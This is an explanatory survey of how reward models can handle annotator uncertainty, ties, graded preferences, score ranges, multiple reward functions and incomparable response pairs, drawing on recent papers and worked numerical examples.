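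Developers could ask annotators how sure they are, separately from how much better one response is. Many scales record only how much better it is. Cohere evaluated its *Command A* (2025) language model on a five-point scale, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, with "tie" in the middle. It merged the strong and weak preferences because keeping them apart did not change how models ranked. However, it found that the finer scale made annotators more confident in their answers. Such a scale cannot show that an annotator is certain of a slight preference, as she might be if two responses differed only by a spelling mistake.

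"Tie" is also ambiguous, because it could mean indifference or indecision. Offering both "equally good" and "not sure" would help, since people contradict themselves somewhat more when they have to choose, as Nielsen and Rigotti found with gambles. But people might answer "not sure" to avoid reading long responses. Developers could include a few pairs with an obvious winner and check who still answers "not sure".

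Response times might reveal doubt without an extra question, since people usually decide more slowly when their preference is weak. In *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025), using response times improved learning from image comparisons. In *ResponseRank*, they were not a useful measure of preference strength for text comparisons, possibly because annotators need more time to read long responses even when the decision is easy.

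Repeating a small share of the pairs would also take fairly little extra work. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked annotators to rate how similar two responses were, then showed them some pairs again after a substantial delay and in the opposite order. Their ratings were highly stable, though judging similarity is a different task from stating a preference.

The most informative check would be to ask the same person about the same pair in different formats. Labels that stay the same are evidence of stable values, but some will stay the same by luck. Suppose an annotator is sure about 60 of 100 pairs and guesses on the other 40. After one change of format, all 60 sure labels and about 20 guesses will be unchanged, so a quarter of the unchanged labels are guesses. A third format would leave about 10 guesses among 70 unchanged labels. More guesses will stay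 the same if every format favours the same feature, such as length, so the formats should differ in ways that could bias answers in opposite directions.

Even a stable label may not measure what the developer intended. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency test. Clearer instructions can fix some problems. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a set of comparisons for testing reward models, they raised the share of comparisons without disagreement among three annotators from 63% to 75%. Developers should therefore improve a confusing task before concluding that people have no preference.

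### Should developers discard the unsure labels?

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the 291 of its 821 usable judgments in which people called one response "much better". In a simulation in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025), reward models made worse decisions as more labels became ambiguous. The simulation created this ambiguity by selecting pairs and replacing their true probabilities with random ones between 40% and 60%, so even a pair with a clear winner could get a nearly random label. This shows that corrupting labels is harmful, but honest labels for close pairs might still be worth keeping.

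Discarding removed almost two-thirds of the judgments in this case, and the remaining comparisons are unusually easy. A reward model trained on them may learn that correct answers beat wrong ones, but not whether a short correct answer beats a long one. It will still have to score both, and comparisons between two correct answers will probably become more common as language models make fewer mistakes. Testing on easy pairs can also hide the problem. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8% of preferences correctly, but this was measured only on the "much better" pairs.

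Discarding inconsistent annotators can distort the data too. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered PluriHarms this way, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The less consistent half of annotators had given harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Perhaps their careless answers had made the prompts look safer than they were. But someone who rates nearly everything at 100 also looks consistent, so the filter may have favoured strict annotators over thoughtful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this filtering improves reward models.

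In another experiment, Wu reversed 30% of the labels in a training set. The smaller of two reward models changed its preferred response in 23% of test pairs when the reversed labels were for the clearest pairs, and in 40% when they were for the closest pairs. Close calls therefore have a large influence on what a reward model learns, as the Bradley-Terry formula implies. If their labels reflect people's values, discarding them loses information, but if they reflect the format, keeping them as ordinary labels could do a lot of damage. Wu's test exaggerates that damage somewhat, because an annotator who guesses will not get every close pair backwards.

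Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, found another use for close pairs. In their dataset, UltraFeedback, AI models had scored the responses, and about half of the pairs differed by less than one point. Close pairs worked badly for training a language model to favour one response over the other. But training it to imitate the higher-scoring response in those pairs gave better results than leaving them out. Imitation could help even if the labels were arbitrary, because when two responses are about equally good, it matters little which one the model imitates.

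Reward models need a different solution, because their task is to compare responses. Developers could keep the close pairs and record that the annotator was unsure, so that the reward model learns not to score one response far above the other. Existing reward models often score close pairs far apart. Zhang and colleagues tested a leading model on MultiPref pairs that most annotators had called ties, and on average it gave the response it scored higher a 76% chance of winning. For pairs with a clear winner, the average was only slightly higher, at 84%.

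## How can reward and ranking models represent incomparability and ranges?

A reward model can represent incomparability if it gives each response several scores and ranks one response above another only when all the scores favor it. Most reward models give each response a single score, which ranks every pair. Developers have extended these models to allow for ties, grades of preference and ranges of scores. These extensions describe people's judgments better than the basic Bradley-Terry formula, but they do not reliably distinguish between a person who is unsure which response is better and one who thinks the two are nearly equal.

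Suppose an annotator can't rank the long response about necklaces (A) against the short one (B). We correct a mistake in A to make A+. She is sure that A+ is better than A, but she still can't rank A+ against B, so by the small-improvement test she was not indifferent between A and B. A model of her preferences should put A+ above A and leave both unranked against B.

### Ties

The two standard tie models are more than 50 years old. In 1967, Rao and Kupper assumed that a judge declares a tie when the difference she perceives is below a threshold, much like Luce's coffee drinker. In 1970, Davidson instead made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. If d is A's lead over B in score, the formulas are:

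| | Rao-Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 1 ÷ (1 + νe^−d) | e^(d/2) ÷ (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2ν) |
| Tie | (ν² − 1) ÷ [(1 + νe^−d)(1 + νe^d)] | 2ν ÷ (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2ν) |

A larger ν makes ties more common. With ν = 3 for Rao-Kupper and ν = 1 for Davidson, evenly matched responses tie half the time. If one response scores 4 higher than the other, the chance of a tie falls to 5% with Rao-Kupper and 21% with Davidson, so a tie suggests that the two scores are close.

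Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, used both formulas to train language models. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. A response's score depends on how much more likely the model has become to produce it since training began. In translation and summarization, adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the results worse. With either tie formula, adding them gave results about as good as leaving them out, and the models changed less from their starting point.

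The models also became better at recognizing ties. On new translations, a model trained by ordinary DPO on clear pairs recognized 33% of the ties, while one trained with ties and the Rao-Kupper formula recognized 72%. But each tied pair consisted of the two translations of a sentence that scored closest on an automatic measure of quality. These pairs were chosen to be nearly equal, so the experiment did not test responses that people find hard to compare.

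*Reward Lightning* (2026) uses a tie model for video because the basic formula often gives tied videos very different scores. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out that tie models were designed for nearly equal competitors, but a missing verdict can have other causes, such as a feature that nobody noticed.

In the necklace example, labelling the two unranked pairs as ties makes training pull the scores of A and A+ towards B's score, and so towards each other, even though the annotator is sure that A+ is better than A. With the values of ν above, the best compromise gives A+ only a 67% chance of beating A, and gives each of the other pairs a 43% chance of a tie.

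The model can do better if it also learns ν. It can then put B halfway between A and A+, with a threshold smaller than the gap between A and A+ but larger than half of it. But suppose we correct a second mistake to make A++, which she prefers to A+ but still can't rank against B. The scores of A and A++ must now differ by more than twice the threshold, while B's score must be within one threshold of both, which is impossible if each option has a single score.

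### Graded answers

Many annotators can say that a response is "slightly better" or "significantly better", but developers often throw this information away. According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024), the developers of Llama 3 collected four grades of preference, merged the top two and discarded the rest.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, keep all the grades. Their model divides the possible leads in score into bands, one for each grade, and learns where the boundaries should be. If a grade's band runs from *l* to *u*, then

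P(grade) = σ(u − d) − σ(l − d), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)

For example, if "slightly better" covers leads from 0.5 to 1.5 and A leads by 1, the annotator has a 24% chance of calling A slightly better. With three grades (A is better, neither, B is better) and symmetric boundaries, the probabilities follow the Rao-Kupper formula.

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models as reward models on two datasets with seven grades of preference. They compared their method with three simpler ways of using the grades, such as giving strong preferences more weight. On two standard tests, RewardBench and RM-Bench, the version of their method with symmetric boundaries had the highest average in 7 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and test.

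The comparison with the basic Bradley-Terry formula was more favourable. With one of the models, errors on RewardBench fell from 433 to 282, and the average error in score was 87% smaller. The second figure may overstate the improvement, because the method penalizes boundaries far from zero, which probably also keeps the scores close together. The model predicted the exact grade for 30% of new pairs and came within one grade for 73%.

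Graded answers don't solve the problem with A and B. The middle grade in this model covers both responses that are about equal and responses the annotator is unsure about. The formula also assumes the same amount of noise in every comparison, so it can't describe someone who always calls A+ slightly better than A, but calls A much better than B one day and much worse the next.

### A range for each response

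A model can allow for different amounts of noise by predicting a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) introduced this approach to detect when annotators' judgments depend on something the model can't see, such as who the annotator is. In the most common version, each response has a mean score μ and a standard deviation s, and

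P(A beats B) = Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) ÷ √(s_A² + s_B²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The Bradley-Terry formula is also a special case of the distributional approach, as *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models can identify pairs of responses that divide annotators. They measured how often a model rates a random divided pair as more divisive than a random pair on which annotators agree. Models that give each response a single score did so 40% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Models that predict a mean and a spread reached about 60%, and a model that predicts the whole distribution of ratings from 1 to 5 reached 65%. Predicting a spread did not make the models noticeably better or worse at picking the preferred response.

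However, choices alone can't determine how wide the distributions are, because the formula gives the same probabilities if we double every mean and every standard deviation. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that two yes/no questions about each response are enough to fix the scale. For example, we could ask whether a response is at least acceptable (a score of 0 or more) and whether it is good (a score of 1 or more).

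| | At least acceptable | Good | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 16% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 69% | 31% | 0.5 | 1.0 |

A direct comparison would show only that each response wins half the time, but the two extra questions also show that judgments of B vary twice as much.

One small language model trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset reached 79.4% accuracy on RewardBench with Bradley-Terry and between 79.9% and 83.8% with this method, depending on where the extra answers came from. On a second test, the gain was at most about two percentage points. Other AI models supplied the extra answers, which the Bradley-Terry model didn't have, so some of the gain may come from the additional information rather than from modelling the spread.

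A range for each response still doesn't handle the necklace example. Suppose A+ has a mean of 0.6 and the same standard deviation as A. The formula gives it a 54% chance of beating B, which is reasonable, but only a 56% chance of beating A. The same problem arises if we give each response an interval and rank two responses only when their intervals don't overlap. The intervals for A and A+ overlap almost completely, so the model leaves them unranked.

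The formula treats the doubt about A and the doubt about A+ as unrelated, but they are the same doubt. On a day when the annotator likes detail, she values both more highly. If the two scores had a correlation of 0.99, A+ would beat A 92% of the time. Zhang and colleagues include a correlation during training, but they base it on how many annotators call the pair a tie. Nobody would call A and A+ a tie, so the correlation would be zero. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) argues more generally that separate distributions lose the information about which judgments belong together, and recommends a set of reward functions instead.

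### Several reward functions

Suppose the annotator is torn between two standards, one for a reader who wants detail and one for a reader in a hurry. We can then score each response separately on both standards.

| | Reader who wants detail | Reader in a hurry |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 5 |
| A+ | 24 | 9 |
| A++ | 28 | 13 |
| B | 10 | 15 |

As with sets of utility functions, one response ranks above another only if it Pareto-dominates the other. Each correction improves the long response by both standards, so A++ ranks above A+ and A+ above A. All three score higher than B by the first standard and lower by the second, so none of them ranks above or below B. A third correction of the same size would raise the long response's scores to 32 and 17, which would rank it above B. Two nearly equal responses, by contrast, would have similar scores by both standards.

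To learn such scores from people, developers have to let them decline to rank a pair. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that forcing a choice can make a fully rational person look irrational. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, therefore propose a formula with four possible answers. If the first response leads by d₁ on one standard and by d₂ on the other, each answer gets a weight:

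- first is better: e^((d₁ + d₂)/2)
- second is better: e^(−(d₁ + d₂)/2)
- indifferent: e^α
- incomparable: e^(β + γ|d₁ − d₂|/√2)

The probability of an answer is its weight divided by the sum of the four weights. The constants α and β reflect how readily the person gives the last two answers, and γ reflects how sensitive she is to conflict between the standards. The table shows the results for the scores above, with α = 2, β = 0 and γ = 0.5.

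| Pair | First is better | Second is better | Indifferent | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ and A | 87% | 0% | 12% | 2% |
| A and B | 0% | 0% | 1% | 99% |
| A+ and B | 4% | 0% | 1% | 95% |
| A and an exact copy | 10% | 10% | 71% | 10% |

With only one standard, the weights for "indifferent" and "incomparable" would both be constants. The ratio of "indifferent" to "incomparable" answers would then be the same for every pair, so a single standard can't explain why a person gives one answer rather than the other.

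The formula lets a large gain by one standard outweigh a small loss by the other. That may be realistic, but it means the model would often rank some pairs that strict Pareto dominance leaves unranked. For example, it gives A++ a 72% chance of being judged better than B.

Drago and colleagues present mainly mathematical results and did not test the formula on human annotators. They prove that any formula of this kind makes training harder, because the procedure can get stuck on scores that are not the best fit. With two standards, annotators' answers determine the scores except for which standard is which and how strongly the two conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of scores fit equally well. Developers could reduce this ambiguity by asking annotators to rate responses by each standard separately, but the annotators would have to know what their standards are.

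### Training on a partial order

Automatic tests provide several scores without human judgment. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, train language models to write programs that must pass several tests. Suppose program A passes only the first test, A+ passes the first and second, and B passes only the third. A+ is better than A, but B is not ranked above or below either.

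Three complete rankings are consistent with this: A+, B, A; then A+, A, B; and B, A+, A. The method, called POLPO, raises the total probability of the three rankings without favouring any of them. For these programs, the total is simply

e^(s_A+) ÷ (e^(s_A+) + e^(s_A))

where s is a program's score. B's score cancels out, so training moves A+ above A and puts no pressure on B.

In a simple programming task with 60 tests, POLPO reached a 90% success rate in all 15 runs, after about 100,000 attempted programs on average. When the reward was the share of tests passed, only 7 of the 15 runs reached that rate within 512,000 attempts. The gains were smaller on MBPP, a standard set of Python problems. A small language model solved 44.7% of the problems after training with POLPO and 42.5% after training with the share-of-tests reward. A larger model solved 67.9% and 66.6%, respectively.

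POLPO learns from a partial order, but the trained model still gives each program a single score, so it can be used to rank A and B. A developer who wants a model to recognize incomparable responses has to keep the separate scores.

Using a set of reward functions instead of one can prevent mistakes on pairs that annotators agree on. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) proves that a single reward function that is a weighted sum of a response's features can rank two responses in the opposite order from every annotator. This can happen when the function is fitted to many people's conflicting judgments about other pairs. A set of reward functions that fits each annotator's judgments would rank the pair correctly, because every function in the set would put the two responses in the same order.

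However, requiring reward functions to agree leaves many pairs unranked. If the functions were unrelated, two would agree on about half of all pairs, five on about 6% and ten on about 0.2%. Real reward functions overlap, so they agree more often, but adding more still tends to leave fewer pairs ranked. The number of ranked pairs also depends on how ties are treated. *GPDPO* (2026) compared responses by correctness and length and found 52,421 rankable pairs when one score could be equal, but only 6,374 when a response had to be strictly better on both.

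A model can also use several reward functions that don't have to agree. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven language models to make the same choices repeatedly. A mixture of several rankings often explained the models' circular preferences better than a single ranking with noise. The mixture resembles Braga's model of preference reversals. It predicts how often each option will be chosen, but it never leaves a pair unranked.

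### Is the model unsure, or is the person?

Developers often train several reward models from different starting points or on different samples of data. These models may rank A and B differently, just as the two standards do. But this may happen only because the models were trained on too little data about such responses, and the annotator herself might have no doubt.

More labels help to separate the two cases because they reduce disagreement between models but not the annotator's own doubt. Suppose an annotator would pick A exactly half the time. With four labels, the observed share typically differs from 50% by about 25 percentage points, so models trained on different samples will disagree. With 400 labels, the typical difference is only 2.5 points, and the models will mostly agree that she picks each response equally often.

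| Check | Too little training data | The person's own imprecision |
|---|---|---|
| Collect more labels for similar pairs | The range shrinks towards a single value | The range settles at a stable width |
| Train several models on different samples | They disagree about the pair | With enough data, they agree that she is unsure |
| Ask the person whether she is sure | She may well be | She is not |

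*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) separates uncertainty caused by lack of data from uncertainty caused by ambiguity in what people want. It measures the first by the variance between several models' estimates, and the second by the variance between repeated human ratings. The repeated ratings need to come from the same person, because otherwise the variance would also include disagreement between people.

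Experiments suggest that models can learn this distinction to some extent. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) reversed some training labels to simulate inconsistent annotators, and separately tested its model on unfamiliar kinds of text. The model detected both sources of uncertainty better than the models it was compared with. However, reversed labels only roughly imitate imprecision.

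Human reports of doubt are a better training signal. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), a model judged concepts in text rather than preferences. Its estimates of human ambiguity correlated with the target at 0.785 when it was trained on labels of annotators' disagreement, and at 0.523 when it wasn't. Its estimates of its own lack of data hardly changed. A reward model could similarly learn to predict both ends of a person's imprecision interval, with a separate margin of error for each end. More data would shrink the margins but not the interval.

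Disagreement between models is an imperfect measure of ignorance, because models trained from the same starting point can all make the same mistake. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared common methods for estimating uncertainty in reward models and found that model size and starting point had the largest effect on performance.

### What should a system do with an unranked pair?

A system can abstain by declining to rank the pair or by showing the user both responses. This avoids inventing a preference but leaves the user more work. Abstaining can also limit what a model learns in training. When no program in a group dominates another, POLPO learns nothing from the group, even if every program failed some of the tests.

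If a correct answer exists but the system is unsure of it, the system can weigh how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −λ, and abstaining scores 0. The system should then answer only if its confidence is above λ ÷ (1 + λ), the threshold given in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025). If λ is 3, the threshold is 75%. *Bounded-Abstention Pairwise Learning to Rank* (2025) instead limits how many pairs a system may leave unranked. Neither rule suits a pair that the person herself can't rank, because it would be incorrect to say she prefers either one.

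Language models don't always abstain when they should. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models partial orders and asked them to compare items that the orders left unranked. In free-form answers, GPT-5.2 reliably identified the items as incomparable, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet almost never did. Newer models have since replaced both.

A question is most useful when the user knows something the system doesn't. Asking whether she wants a quick or detailed answer could settle the choice between A and B. Asking which response she prefers is less useful if she is unsure, because her answer may depend on the wording. Questions also take up the user's time, and current tests can discourage them. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge gave an average of 6.94 out of 10 to responses that asked for clarification, and 8.48 to responses that covered several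 interpretations of an ambiguous request.

A system can toss a coin when two responses are unranked. This is quick and doesn't consistently favour long or short responses, but random choices can add up to a loss. Suppose the system starts with A+, compares it with B, then compares whichever it keeps with A. If it tosses a coin for each unranked pair, it has a 25% chance of ending up with A, which the annotator is sure is worse than A+. Mandler's rule prevents this because the system would keep A+ until it found something clearly better, but the result then depends on which response came first.

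Developers also shouldn't fill gaps in training data with random labels. If a developer labels both A versus B and A+ versus B by tossing a coin, a single-score reward model learns that A and A+ are each equal to B, which again pushes the scores of A and A+ closer together.

A system with a range for each response can also choose cautiously, by picking the response whose range has the highest low end. When Fang and colleagues picked the best of several responses this way, a separate reward model gave the chosen responses higher scores on average. Caution makes sense if a wide range means that the system has too little information about a response. If the range reflects the user's own imprecision, the same rule will keep favoring responses that nobody has mixed feelings about, even when she would have been just as happy with a more unusual one.
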